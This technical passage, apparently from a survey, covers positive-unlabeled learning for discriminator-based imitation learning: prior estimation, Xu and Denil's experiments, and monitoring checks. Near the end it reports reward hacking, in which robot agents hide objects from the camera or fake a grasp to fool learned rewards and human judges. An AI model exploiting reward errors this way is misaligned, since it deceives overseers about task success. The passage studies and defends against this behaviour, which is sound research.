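Another approach drops the propensities and makes two assumptions about the states. *Separability* means some classifier of the chosen type can divide positives from negatives without error. *Smoothness* means similar states tend to have the same label.

If the classes are separable, a simple rule is to choose, from the classifiers that label every demonstration positive, the one that labels the fewest rollouts positive. (The survey by Bekker and Davis has "fewest negative", which must be a slip, because labeling everything positive would then be best.) *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples – Finite Size Sample Bounds* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) proves that the rule works under SAR without knowledge of the class prior. The number of demonstrations it needs is inversely proportional to the lowest value of p_E/p_P. In the two-route example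 that value is 0.11, so the expert has to record about nine times as many demonstrations as an unbiased expert would. The required number of rollouts doesn't change.

Mansouri and Ben-David's result for SAR assumes that the expert stays within the range of the agent's behavior. Early in training, the expert reaches states that the agent has never visited, such as a completed lift. For this case, they show that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so their guarantees have no practical value for camera images.

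Smoothness leads to *two-step* methods, which first pick out unlabeled examples that are almost certainly negative and then train an ordinary classifier on those and the demonstrations. Bekker and Davis describe a way to pick them that hides some of the labeled positives among the unlabeled examples as "spies". After training a classifier on this mixture, the method treats an unlabeled example as negative only if it scores below every spy. A single right-hand spy would keep most right-hand rollouts from being treated as negative. But with ten spies drawn at random from the 50 demonstrations, there is a 31% chance that none of them went right. Peng and Billard (2024) use distance from the demonstrations instead. They apply it to safety constraints in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, because they think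 SCAR may be unrealistic. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) cleans the data by clustering.

Separability suits a fixed safety rule, where each state is either allowed or forbidden. It suits a reward model less well, because the first second of a lift can lead to success or failure and so has no single correct label. Neither assumption helps with a method the expert never shows. If the right-hand route is far from all demonstrations, a distance rule will label it a failure with high confidence.

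### Practical checks

The easiest check is to compare how often each method, starting position and recovery that matters for the task occurs in the demonstrations and in a sample of successful rollouts. For a method that always works, the ratio of its shares in the two sets predicts its PU score.

Teisseyre and colleagues offer a formal test for single-sample data:

1. Train a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled examples.
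2. Estimate the set of positives by taking all labeled examples and enough of the highest-scoring unlabeled ones to match the class prior.
3. Measure how much the features of the labeled examples differ from those of the estimated positives.
4. Assign labels at random within the estimated positives, measure the difference again, and repeat many times.
5. Reject SCAR if the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones.

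They report that the test detected various kinds of bias and, on most datasets, kept false alarms near the chosen rate. For the arm, each example should be a whole attempt, because neighboring frames are so similar that their similarity alone could lead the test to reject SCAR. The test may also miss successes unlike any demonstration, because step 2 selects for comparison the unlabeled examples that most resemble the labeled ones.

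Holding out demonstrations can show whether the discriminator generalizes, but only if they differ from the ones used for training. A random tenth of the recordings will score well because it contains the same habits as the rest. A more informative test is to retrain the discriminator without one demonstrator, or without any right-hand trips, and then score the omitted recordings. Low scores suggest that the discriminator will also reject other acceptable behavior it hasn't seen.

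The most direct check is to have a person watch some of the low-scoring rollouts, where misjudged successes end up. This is the only one of these checks that can find acceptable behavior with no counterpart in the demonstrations. In the two-route example, watching ten right-hand trips would show which account is true, because all ten would be successes under one account and almost none under the other. If a reviewer watches 50 randomly chosen low-scoring attempts and finds none acceptable, then probably fewer than 6% of all low-scoring attempts are acceptable. The sample should cover each route and starting region, or the reviewer could miss a rare method.

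### Which remedy suits which bias

Correcting for a bias that isn't there can reduce accuracy and slow training. Teisseyre and colleagues compared a SCAR method with a SAR method on seven datasets where SCAR held. The SCAR method was more accurate on four and tied on one, and it trained about 3 to 14 times faster. On a sample of CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 71.8% for the SAR method. Teisseyre and colleagues still consider it worse to miss a real bias than to detect one that isn't there.

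| What the expert did | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Favored one method but showed others a few times | Weights for each method, or more recordings of the rare ones | A better estimate of η |
| Avoided hard starting points | New demonstrations from those points; comparing expert and agent within groups of similar starts | More demonstrations from easy starts |
| Never showed a recovery | Demonstrations that begin where the agent has fumbled; reviewed rollouts added as positives | Any weighting of the existing demonstrations |
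| Left out borderline successes | Using the ranking, with a cutoff chosen from reviewed rollouts | Reading the score as a probability |
| Reacted to something the sensors don't record | Recording it | A propensity model based on the recorded features |

New demonstrations are usually the safest choice because they add information about the neglected behavior, while weighting relies more heavily on the few examples already there. Weights also go out of date as the agent's behavior changes. If the agent in the two-route example moves to an even split, the correct weights become 0.56 on the left and 5 on the right. Under the old weights of 0.11 and 9, the left-hand route would score 0.20, and the discriminator would start to reject the route the expert prefers.

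## Setting the class prior while the policy changes

The PU loss requires a class prior η, whose correct value changes during training as the policy improves and the replay buffer fills or discards old attempts.

### Which share η measures

η is the share of acceptable states among the unlabeled states in the discriminator's training batches. These states come from the buffer, which mixes rollouts from old and new policies. Suppose the arm adds rollouts in equal blocks, and 0%, 20% and 60% of the states in the first three blocks are acceptable. After the third block η is 0.27, although the current policy stands at 0.60. The table continues the example with a policy that stays at 60%.

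| After block | Current policy | Buffer with the last three blocks | Buffer that keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 40% |

If a team measures the current policy's share after block 3 and enters 0.60 into the loss, it is using more than twice the correct value. Drawing the unlabeled batches from the latest block alone would make 0.60 correct, but the discriminator would train on fewer kinds of failure. If the program samples some stored states more often than others, η is the share in the batches, which may differ from the share in the buffer.

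Because η is a proportion of states rather than attempts, long failures lower it. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed, and successes end after 200 steps while failures run for 400, then 12,000 of the 28,000 states, or 43%, come from successes. Every episode in Xu and Denil's lifting task lasts 400 steps, so episode length has no such effect there, but η still depends on which frames count as positive. Suppose the banana is in the air for the last 100 steps of a successful attempt. At a 60% success rate, η is 0.60 if every frame of a success counts as positive, but 0.15 if only the frames with a raised banana do. In the second case, the first 300 frames of each demonstration no longer belong among the positives.

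### The ablation on the lifting task

Xu and Denil trained the lifting agent with several fixed values of η. After each policy converged, they tested the discriminator on held-out expert demonstrations and recorded failures. It tended to classify everything as failure when η was low, and classified everything as success when η was high. At η = 0.5, it classified both sets correctly, and the policy also performed best.

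Xu and Denil chose η by this kind of search, and the chosen values don't match how often the agents succeeded. The lowest value, 0.25, was for walking, where the agent came close to the expert, and the highest, 0.7, was for stacking, where it fell well short. The tuned value therefore seems to reflect more than the contents of the buffer, and may also compensate for other errors, such as memorized demonstrations. Similarly, Kiryo and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result with a prior that was 20% too high. Xu and Denil add that the best value depends on the number of demonstrations as well as on the task.

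At the end of the lifting run with η = 0.5, the discriminator classified about half of the rollout states as successes, and Xu and Denil describe this as correctly approximating the class prior. The agreement is weak evidence that 0.5 was the true share. The best score for a state is η · p_E(s)/p_U(s), so its average over the rollouts is

Σ p_U(s) · η · p_E(s)/p_U(s) = η · Σ p_E(s) = η.

The average score therefore equals the value of η used in the loss, as long as the rollouts cover the demonstrated states and no score reaches its upper limit of 1. A discriminator trained with η = 0.3 would then have an average score of 0.3 even if the true class prior were different.

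Xu and Denil called choosing η adaptively, instead of keeping it fixed, an open challenge.

### When the data can reveal η

Statisticians have studied the same problem for fixed datasets under the name *mixture proportion estimation*. For the lifting task, suppose each attempt spends 300 steps approaching the banana, then 100 steps either holding it in the air, if the attempt succeeds, or fumbling, if it fails. The expert always succeeds, the agent succeeds in 60% of attempts, and every frame of a successful attempt counts as positive.

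| Kind of state | Share of demonstrations | Share of rollouts | Rollouts ÷ demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Holding | 25% | 15% | 0.60 |
| Fumbling | 0% | 10% | none |

The true η is 0.60, but the data would also fit an η of 0.30, with half of the apparent successes being failures that look the same. Garg and colleagues show that any value between 0 and the true share fits, because the surplus successes can be counted as failures without changing the overall mixture. A value of 0.70 is impossible because successful holds alone would make up at least 0.7 × 25% = 17.5% of the rollouts, and all holds together make up only 15%. The data therefore give only an upper limit on η, which is the smallest ratio in the last column.

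To take the ceiling as the answer, we must assume *irreducibility*, which Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced in 2010. It means that the failures contain no hidden portion distributed exactly like the successes. Irreducibility identifies η, but an estimate may approach it arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) explains that convergence is faster under a stronger assumption, that some region contains a minimum share of the successes and no failures. In the example, holding is such a region, but approaching isn't.

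The ceiling can be too high or too low. If the hand hides a slipping banana from the camera in half of the fumbling states, those states look exactly like holding. Apparent holds then make up 20% of the rollouts, and the ceiling rises to 0.80. The ceiling can be too low if the demonstrations are unrepresentative. In the earlier example of two safe routes, every rollout was acceptable, but the ceiling was 0.11 because the agent rarely took the expert's favorite route.

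### Three estimators for a fixed dataset

Elkan and Noto's classifier separates labeled from unlabeled examples, and its ideal output never exceeds the label frequency f, the fraction of positives that are labeled. In the example, pooling 1,000 demonstration states with 1,000 rollout states gives an ideal output of 750/1,500 = 0.50 for approaching and 250/400 = 0.625 for holding. The maximum, 0.625, equals f because the pool contains 1,000 labeled and 600 unlabeled positives. Solving f = 1,000/(1,000 + 1,000η) then gives a class prior of η = 0.60.

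Elkan and Noto prefer the average output over held-out labeled examples to the maximum, which is noisy because it depends on a single example. In the lifting example this average is 0.53, which gives η = 0.88. The average is correct only if every demonstrated state is certain to be a success, and the approaching states aren't. Ramaswamy and colleagues confirm that, even with unlimited data, this estimator is exact only when successes and failures never overlap. If the network outputs 0.99 for just one demonstration state, using the maximum instead lowers the estimate of η to 0.01.

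Elkan and Noto also write that the prior η can't be identified when the labeled and unlabeled data come from separate samples, as they do in imitation. Without further assumptions, this is true, but it's equally true of single-sample data. Their single-sample derivation sets the probability of being positive to 1 for every labeled example, which assumes that the classes don't overlap. The same assumption would identify η in two-sample data.

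*Kernel mean matching.* Ramaswamy and colleagues avoid training a classifier. A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two examples are, and it lets each dataset be summarized by an average called its kernel mean. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate value of η.
2. Subtract η times the demonstrations' mean from the rollouts' mean and rescale the result. This is the mean that the failures would need to have.
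3. Find the weighted average of recorded states that comes closest to it, using no negative weights.
4. Raise η until the remaining distance starts to grow.

In the example, a candidate of 0.60 leaves no holding states among the failures. A candidate of 0.70 leaves −2.5%, which no set of real examples can match. Finite samples blur the turning point, so the algorithm looks for a jump in the slope of the distance. On six standard datasets with 400 to 3,200 examples, it matched or beat its competitors on all but one. Its search stops at 0.90, so it would need a higher limit for an agent that nearly always succeeds.

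*Best bin estimation.* Garg and colleagues also start with a classifier that separates demonstrations from rollouts, but they use it only to rank states. For each cutoff c, they compute the share q_U(c) of held-out rollouts that score above it and the corresponding share q_P(c) of held-out demonstrations. Since the rollouts are a mixture,

q_U(c)/q_P(c) = η + (1 − η) · q_N(c)/q_P(c),

where q_N(c) is the share of failures above the cutoff. The second term disappears if only successes score that high. In the example, a cutoff just below the holding states leaves 15% of the rollouts and 25% of the demonstrations, which gives 0.60. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) describes this requirement, a top group made up almost entirely of positives, as a variation of irreducibility.

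The smallest observed ratio would be a poor estimate, because it is zero whenever a single demonstration state outscores every rollout. Garg and colleagues therefore add a margin of error to each ratio, choose the cutoff with the lowest total, and return the ratio at that cutoff. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which uses this method in training, omits the margin from its short summary of the method. Garg and colleagues' printed algorithm swaps the definitions of the two shares, so code that follows it literally would invert the ratio.

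The margin of error is wide for small samples. With 10,000 independent rollout states and 1,000 independent demonstration states, Garg and colleagues' bound puts the ratio for holding within 0.16 of its true value with 90% confidence. With 50 independent demonstrations, the margin grows to 0.52. Real errors are usually smaller than such worst-case bounds, but 50 demonstrations are few for this purpose.

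The next table shows the average errors that Garg and colleagues report when the true prior is 0.5. Their combined method runs best bin estimation before each pass of a filter that discards likely positives from the unlabeled data.

| Data | Combined method | Best bin | Kernel mean matching | Elkan and Noto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.168 | 0.192 |
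| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.331 | 0.226 |
| MNIST, low digits against high | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| IMDb, film reviews | 0.008 | 0.011 | not tested | 0.120 |

Garg and colleagues gave the best bin and Elkan–Noto estimators an advantage in the comparison by using the true labels to decide when to stop training their classifiers. With further training, those estimates got much worse as the network memorized unlabeled positives as negatives. The combined method stayed accurate, but it needs a warm start. An untrained classifier ranks states almost at random, so any cutoff admits similar shares of demonstrations and rollouts, and the early estimates are often close to 1.

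### Estimating a prior that has shifted

Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2026), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, address a problem closer to imitation. They have positives, an older unlabeled sample with a known prior, and a newer unlabeled sample with an unknown one. Their estimator compares how far the kernel mean of each unlabeled sample lies from the mean of the positives:

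1 − η_new = (1 − η_old) · d_new/d_old.

Here d_old is the older sample's distance, and d_new is the newer sample's distance measured in the same direction. The formula works because a sample's mean moves away from the positives in proportion to its share of failures. If the second block of rollouts is 80% failures and the third is half as far from the demonstrations, the third is 40% failures, so its η is 0.60. The calculation doesn't require training a classifier.

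The method requires that successes and failures look the same in both samples, so that only their proportions change. This is plausible for a disease that becomes more common, but not for a robot that is learning. Early failures may show the arm waving above the tray, while later ones show it closing just beside the banana. If 80% of the third block were still failures, but these were half as far from the demonstrations, the estimate would also be 0.60, wrongly indicating progress.

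Mielniczuk and colleagues tested a related violation by shifting the positives in synthetic data. Small shifts had little effect, but larger ones increased the error. Errors in the older prior also carried over, with more effect when that prior was 0.5 than when it was 0.1 or 0.2. On CIFAR-10, with the prior rising from 0.1 to 0.8, the average error was only 0.02. But for the image datasets, the researchers selected the 30 features most correlated with the true class, which someone with only positive and unlabeled data couldn't do. Computing time is another limit. The method took 84 seconds on 2,000 synthetic examples and 55 minutes on 10,000, although using a random subset of pairs would reduce the time.

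Estimating η for the latest block also helps to interpret scores for the current policy. If η is 0.27 in the buffer and 0.60 in the latest block, and only the proportions of successes and failures differ, then a state that scores 0.20 has about a 50% chance of being a success when the current policy produces it. The general formula that Mielniczuk and colleagues give for this cutoff has the wrong numerator and would give 0.80 instead of 0.20.

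### What an unknown prior costs

If estimates of η are this fragile, it would be convenient to do without one. The rule that Mansouri and Ben-David analyze for separable classes does so. When every classifier in the chosen family makes some mistakes, however, they prove that no method can guarantee an error rate below

max(η, 1 − η) / min(η, 1 − η)

times that of the best classifier, however much data it has. The factor is 1 at η = 0.5 and 4 at η = 0.2.

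Mansouri and Ben-David's proof needs only one kind of state. Suppose all the data consist of approaching frames, and either 20% or 80% of those in the rollouts lead to success. The recordings look the same in both cases, so a learner has to guess which case it is in. The best single label is wrong 20% of the time, but a learner that guesses incorrectly will be wrong 80% of the time. They also give a method that gets arbitrarily close to the limit with enough data, so the factor can't be improved.

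An approximate prior helps. If the estimate is k times the true value and k is above one half, their large-sample bound on the error is the best possible error multiplied by the larger of 2k − 1 and 1/(2k − 1). The factor is 1.5 for an estimate 25% too high, 2 for one 25% too low, and 3 for one twice the true value. At half the true value, there is no guarantee. This agrees with Kiryo and colleagues' finding that a prior that is too low usually does more harm than one that is too high. However, both this bound and those of Kiryo and colleagues assume a fixed population, which a changing policy doesn't provide.

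### Choosing η inside the training loop

Xu and Denil tested only a fixed value of the class prior, η. An engineer could instead raise η on a schedule, estimate it repeatedly, or measure it by hand-labeling some rollouts. The arguments for these alternatives are based mainly on how the loss and the estimators work.

A *fixed value* is the simplest to implement, but finding a good one requires training a whole policy for each candidate. Someone must then judge which policy is best, and on a real robot that means grading attempts by hand. No single value stays correct throughout training either: in the three-block buffer at the start of this section, 0.5 is too high through block 4 and too low from block 5. Given the tuned values in Xu and Denil's experiments, a moderately high value may still be a reasonable starting point when the discriminator tends to memorize.

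A *schedule* raises η along a planned curve, for example from 0.05 to 0.60 over the first million steps. It adds almost no computation, but the engineer again needs trial runs to choose the start, end and speed. Guo and colleagues' experiment with image generators gives some support for starting low, because a constant prior of 0.5 produced the worst images early in training. The main danger is that η keeps rising when the policy learns more slowly than planned or gets worse after a good start. The discriminator then becomes more lenient while the agent needs correcting.

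A *running estimate* updates η from the data instead. Every few thousand steps, the program could apply best bin estimation to held-out demonstrations and a sample from the buffer, then move η part of the way toward the result. Holding out ten of 50 demonstrations leaves only 40 for training. Classifier errors also distort the estimate. An untrained classifier gives an estimate near 1, and one that tells demonstrations from rollouts by the gripper's color gives 0, because every demonstration then outscores every rollout.

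The greater risk is a feedback loop. The discriminator's scores shape the policy, the policy fills the buffer, and a classifier trained on that buffer sets the η that determines the next scores. Suppose the discriminator can't distinguish a hand holding the banana from one merely hiding it. In the lifting example, the estimate is 0.60 when no rollouts contain this trick. If the trick replaces ordinary fumbling in 5% of rollout states, the estimate rises to 0.80, and at 10% it reaches 1. The true share of acceptable states is still 0.60, but the loss is now computed as if there were no failures left. Each increase in η raises the scores of rollouts, including those with the trick, which reinforces it further.

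The loop can also lower η. If the discriminator misses a new kind of success, a low estimate of η reduces the reward for that success further, and the policy may stop producing it. Estimating η from the discriminator's own average score would be worse, because that average tends to match whichever η is already in use. A separate classifier removes this circularity, but if it uses the same camera images, the hidden banana can cause it to make errors too. Slow updates and limits on η give people more time to notice a problem, but they don't correct it.

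A *hand-labeled anchor* brings in information from outside the loop. A person watches a random sample of rollouts and records which states are acceptable, using the same definition as for the demonstrations. Stored rollouts never change, so their labels stay valid, and it's enough to label a sample from each new block and drop those labels when the block leaves the buffer. In the opening example, the reviewer might label one state from each of 50 different attempts per block and find 0, 10 and 30 acceptable states in the three blocks. That gives η = 40/150 = 0.27, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. If the blocks differed in size, each block's result would need to be weighted by its share of the buffer.

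The method requires human time throughout training and is imprecise when successes are rare. If 2% of states are acceptable, 50 labels will contain no success about 36% of the time. Reviewing only the highest-scoring rollouts would make successes easier to find but overestimate η. A reviewer may also miss a slipping banana if they have only the discriminator's camera view, so a second camera is worth adding.

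For a real robot, regular hand-labeled samples are the safest of these options. A running estimate can update η between samples if the program keeps η within the range the labels support. If the estimate rises while the share of samples labeled acceptable stays flat, the reviewer should look at the highest-scoring recent rollouts before training continues.

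## Monitoring the discriminator during imitation training

Xu and Denil's simulated experiments, published in 2019, are the main evidence that PU learning improves imitation. Both the original paper and its 2020 revision include a simple test for discriminator overfitting that other teams can run while a policy is training.

### Results on three tasks

Xu and Denil trained agents to walk and to stack blocks, as well as to lift the banana. The walker is a two-legged figure from a standard benchmark and earns reward for moving forward. In the stacking task, the arm has to put the red block on the blue one. The discriminators received only images, which for the arm came from two cameras at 64 × 64 pixels. Walking and lifting had 50 demonstrations each and stacking had 200, all from trained policies.

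Xu and Denil compared GAIL without regularization, GAIL with heavy data augmentation, the unbiased PU loss and the non-negative PU loss. Both PU methods used the same augmentation as the augmented GAIL. Each learning curve is the average of five runs.

On the walker, all four methods came close to the expert, so this task gives little evidence about which loss is better. On lifting, GAIL without regularization overfitted from the start and the policy didn't learn. GAIL with augmentation did learn, but the non-negative PU method learned much faster, reached a higher peak and came close to the expert. On stacking, the discriminator of augmented GAIL began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The non-negative method fell short of the best possible performance, but its peak was well above GAIL's.

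These results, from 2019 and 2020, have two weaknesses as a comparison. Xu and Denil tuned η separately for each task, and GAIL has no such setting, so the PU methods got an extra round of tuning. Xu and Denil also plot the unbiased PU method on the manipulation tasks without discussing it, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the PU loss and how much from the floor.

### Scores on four sets of states

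To see what the discriminators had learned, Xu and Denil tracked the share of states classified as success in four sets during the lifting task, with η = 0.5:

- the demonstrations used for training
- demonstrations held out of training
- recorded failures, also held out
- rollouts from the replay buffer.

The first three sets stayed the same throughout. GAIL's discriminator kept classifying the training demonstrations as successes, but it accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out demonstrations. The non-negative discriminator accepted 100% of the demonstrations in both sets. Both discriminators rejected nearly all the recorded failures.

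Held-out scores can fall without overfitting, because GAIL's ideal score for a success drifts down as the agent improves, in some states below 0.5. But this drift would also lower the scores of the training demonstrations, which come from the same expert. Only memorization explains why the held-out scores fell and the training scores didn't. Memorization matters for the policy because the discriminator hasn't memorized images of the agent's successes either. If it gives low scores to new recordings of the expert, it will probably give low scores to the agent's successes as well.

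The failures may have been an easy test. Failed and successful lifts usually start alike, so a share near 0% suggests that these failures differed from the expert's behavior almost immediately, as an untrained arm's would. If so, the result is weak evidence about near misses, such as a hand closing just beside the banana.

### Why half the rollouts counted as successes

At the end of training, the non-negative discriminator classified about half of the rollout states as successes, although the policy was by then lifting the banana nearly as well as the expert. Every frame of a demonstration counts as positive, so nearly every state this policy visits should count as a success too. The 50% may therefore reflect the setting η = 0.5 rather than the true share of successes in the rollouts.

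This is an inference, and 50% may still be correct because the buffer also holds old failures. The table shows the average scores to expect under three explanations, assuming the latest policy succeeds in 95% of its states and η is 0.5.

| Explanation | Held-out demonstrations | Whole buffer | Latest rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old failures fill half the buffer, and the scores are correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
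| The buffer is 95% successes, and the discriminator can't tell the agent's from the expert's | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The buffer is 95% successes, and the discriminator rejects almost half of them for not looking like the expert's | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The held-out demonstrations stayed at 100%, which rules out the middle row. This is true even if the reported figure is the share of states scoring above 0.5 rather than an average score, because 95% of the buffer would then have counted as successes. The other two rows differ only in the latest rollouts, which Xu and Denil didn't score separately.

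The share of rollouts classified as successes grew as the policy improved, so the discriminator was responding to real progress for at least part of the run. However, Xu and Denil's 2019 version describes the PU objective as a regularizer that pushes some proportion of the unlabeled data toward the positive class. Which examples it pushes depends on the classifier's inductive bias, meaning the patterns its design makes easiest to learn. In their ablation, a high enough η also made the discriminator classify recorded failures as successes.

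If the last row is correct, almost half of the agent's good states earn little reward, and the discriminator is again separating expert from agent, which the PU loss was supposed to prevent.

### The test with different blocks

Xu and Denil also made it easy for the discriminator to identify where an image came from without judging the agent's behavior. In this version of the lifting task, the demonstrations showed 5 cm cubes next to the banana, while the agent trained among blocks measuring 4 × 4 × 8 cm. A person might not notice the change, since the two shapes have almost the same volume, but the discriminator can use it to identify the source of every image.

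The non-negative PU method still outperformed GAIL. Xu and Denil also claim that performance stayed near the optimum despite the change, but they make this stronger claim about their method for filtering a supervised reward, not about imitation.

The PU method probably helps here because the floor keeps the discriminator from using the cubes to reject every rollout. No rollout contains the expert's cubes, so an ideal discriminator would give every rollout a score of 0. If the demonstrations score 0.99, their average loss for the label "negative" is 4.61. With η = 0.5 and β = 0, the rollouts' average loss for that label then has to be at least 2.30, or the algorithm takes a reversed step. The rollouts would reach that minimum if half scored 0.99 and the rest near 0, or if all of them scored 0.90.

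Rollouts with a raised banana probably get the high scores, since they look more like the demonstrations in other respects. The loss doesn't guarantee this, however, and η still determines how much high scoring the floor requires. The experiment also covers only one task and one kind of visual difference.

### The late decline

The 2019 version claims that the PU formulation "largely eliminates the overfitting problem in GAIL" and that the non-negative method beats GAIL "at convergence". The 2020 version instead compares the methods "at peak performance". It adds that the method doesn't entirely eliminate overfitting, and that performance on the manipulation tasks tends to level off and eventually decline. The experiments therefore show that the method can produce a better policy than GAIL, but not that the policy will stay as good if training continues.

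Xu and Denil blame interacting components, but the fixed η may also contribute. Once successes make up more than half the buffer, η = 0.5 is too low, and the loss lowers the scores of some successes. This could produce a peak followed by a decline, but Xu and Denil didn't test this explanation.

In a simulator, the true reward shows when to stop training. On a real robot, the learned reward is a poor substitute, because its average can fall while the policy improves and rise while the policy exploits a mistake in the learned reward. A safer method is to save the policy and discriminator at regular intervals and have a person grade attempts by each saved policy. Each policy needs many attempts, because a difference between 16 and 12 successes out of 20 could easily be chance.

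### A monitoring procedure

The four-set test needs a few additions before it can serve as a routine check:

1. Before training, set aside about ten of 50 demonstrations. Hold out whole recordings, not single frames.
2. Collect failures that a person has checked, including near misses, and add new kinds as they appear.
3. Every few thousand updates, score samples of the training demonstrations, held-out demonstrations, failures and whole buffer. Score the latest rollouts separately. Turn off augmentation and dropout for this.
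4. Log the average score and the share above 0.5 for each set, along with the share of batches that trigger a reversed step.
5. Have a person watch some of the latest rollouts, without seeing the scores, and record which ones succeed.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations stay high, held-out ones fall | The discriminator is memorizing | Lower its learning rate, strengthen augmentation or add demonstrations |
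| Failures rise along with everything else | η is too high | Check η against hand labels and lower it |
| Both sets of demonstrations fall, and so do the rollouts | η is too low, or reversed steps are too frequent | Check η and the log of reversed steps |
| The fixed sets look right, but the latest rollouts score low and the reviewer sees successes | The discriminator recognizes the source or the expert's habits, or η is out of date | Compare matched images; add the reviewed successes to the positives |
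| The latest rollouts score high, but the reviewer sees failures | The policy is exploiting an error | Pause training and go back to an earlier checkpoint |

The reviewer is essential because results on the three fixed sets can look perfect even when the discriminator has learned nothing about the task. For example, a discriminator that relies only on the gripper's color will accept the held-out demonstrations and reject the failures, because the color differs between the two sources. Only a successful rollout with a low score would expose the problem.

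Overall accuracy is even less informative, as the stable but unsuccessful GAIL run in *KlaskTron-IL* showed. The researchers learned more by plotting the discriminator's raw score against the distance between peg and ball. The score fell steadily as the distance grew. For the arm, an engineer could render the same grasp with cubes and with the longer blocks. A large difference between the two scores would show that the discriminator is using the blocks to score the grasp.

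Checked failures can also go into the loss. The 2019 version proposes a risk that uses positives, negatives and unlabeled data together:

R = R_U⁺ + R_U⁻ − η · R_P⁻ − (1 − η) · R_N⁺.

Here R_U⁺ is the average loss on rollouts when they are labeled "positive", and R_N⁺ is the same average for the labeled failures. The formula uses the PU subtraction twice, once to find the loss on failures and once to find the loss on successes. With the logistic loss, both subtracted terms can grow without limit, so each difference would need its own floor. Xu and Denil didn't test this loss. Failures used in this loss can't also serve as a held-out set, so some should be kept back.

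### Later tests and what is missing

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the lifting and stacking experiments. The closest is the large study by Orsini and colleagues, which included the PU loss among seven ways to regularize a discriminator. It covered ten simulated tasks with 11 demonstrations each, and the networks received measurements instead of images.

Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, performed best overall, and ordinary methods such as dropout were close behind. On the four easiest locomotion tasks, no regularizer helped much, which fits Xu and Denil's walker result. The PU loss did better than spectral normalization on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. This is encouraging for real use, but there were only two such tasks, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some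 of the hammering demonstrations were failures.

The study also found that the PU loss worked much better without the floor on the tasks with a simulated hand, but better with it on the locomotion tasks. Of the three values of η tested, the highest, 0.7, worked well on most tasks. The PU loss was also sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate and worked best at 0.000001, a tenth of the rate that Xu and Denil used. The best rate for an image network may differ, but the result supports lowering the learning rate first when the held-out scores fall.

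Xu and Denil compared their method only with versions of GAIL, not with other remedies such as TRAIL or the information bottleneck. They also didn't compare it with methods that have no discriminator competing against the policy. This second gap is significant because Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, tuned GAIL and a range of related algorithms in the same setup, and their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods. A comparison with imitation methods developed since 2020 would be even more useful.

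The experiments also used no human demonstrators or real robots. Human recordings are harder to learn from because people pause to think, vary their speed and may solve the same task in different ways. Orsini and colleagues found that human demonstrations called for smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularization, which suggests that such demonstrations are easier to overfit. Xu and Denil's policies did not have to rely on camera images. A policy that did would probably learn more slowly, giving the discriminator more time to memorize the demonstrations.

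## Switching off a reward model where it is unreliable

A discriminator that memorizes the demonstrations gives the agent too little reward, whereas a reward model trained on annotated states tends to give too much. A person or a simulator assigns a number to each state in a set of recordings, and a network r_φ(s) learns to predict that number from the camera image. (The subscript distinguishes it from the density ratio r(s).) Annotation is expensive, so the recordings cover only a small part of what the arm could do. Outside that part the predictions are unreliable, and training steers the policy toward states where the predicted reward is too high.

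An agent can exploit a reward model's errors even if the model is right on average. Suppose the true reward is 0.1 in each of 1,000 states that nobody annotated, and the model's errors there are random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 0.75. An agent that tries all these states and returns to the one with the highest prediction is returning to the state whose reward the model overestimates most.

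Xu and Denil call such mistakes *reward delusions* and show one from each of their tasks:

- In walking, the figure holds a pose that looks like a stride but doesn't move, and the predicted reward is high.
- In lifting, the gripper moves out of the camera's view and the arm drops the banana, but the predicted reward stays high.
- In stacking, the arm hides all the objects from the camera.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general vision-language model judged whether a robot had assembled a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. People can be fooled too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robot that learned from human judgments to hold its claw between the camera and an object, which made it look as if it had grasped the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made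 depth easier to judge.

### How the gate works

Xu and Denil keep the reward model and add a discriminator that can switch it off:

r̂(s) = r_φ(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

A discriminator score near 1 now means that the reward estimate is reliable, not that the state is a success. An annotated image of an arm waving above an untouched banana is a positive if the reward model correctly predicts a reward near 0. The annotated states are the positives, and the replay buffer is the unlabeled data. The class prior η is the fraction of buffer states for which the reward model is reliable. The discriminator uses the same non-negative PU loss as in imitation, and the reward model trains separately.

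The 2019 version of the paper explains that it treats annotated states as positives because the reward model was trained on them, so an engineer can confirm from the training error that its predictions there are accurate. But a large network can memorize the annotations and still be wrong about the next frame, so the error on held-out annotated trajectories is a better test. Neither error shows whether the annotations are right. If an annotator mistakes a claw in front of an object for a grasp, the reward model trains on the false reward and the gate learns to let it through.

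The rollouts can't serve as negatives, because many show states that the reward model scores correctly. Xu and Denil expect that labeling them all unreliable would make the discriminator overfit as GAIL's does. The gate would then switch off the reward model even for a good grasp that differs from the annotated ones only in the position of the blocks.

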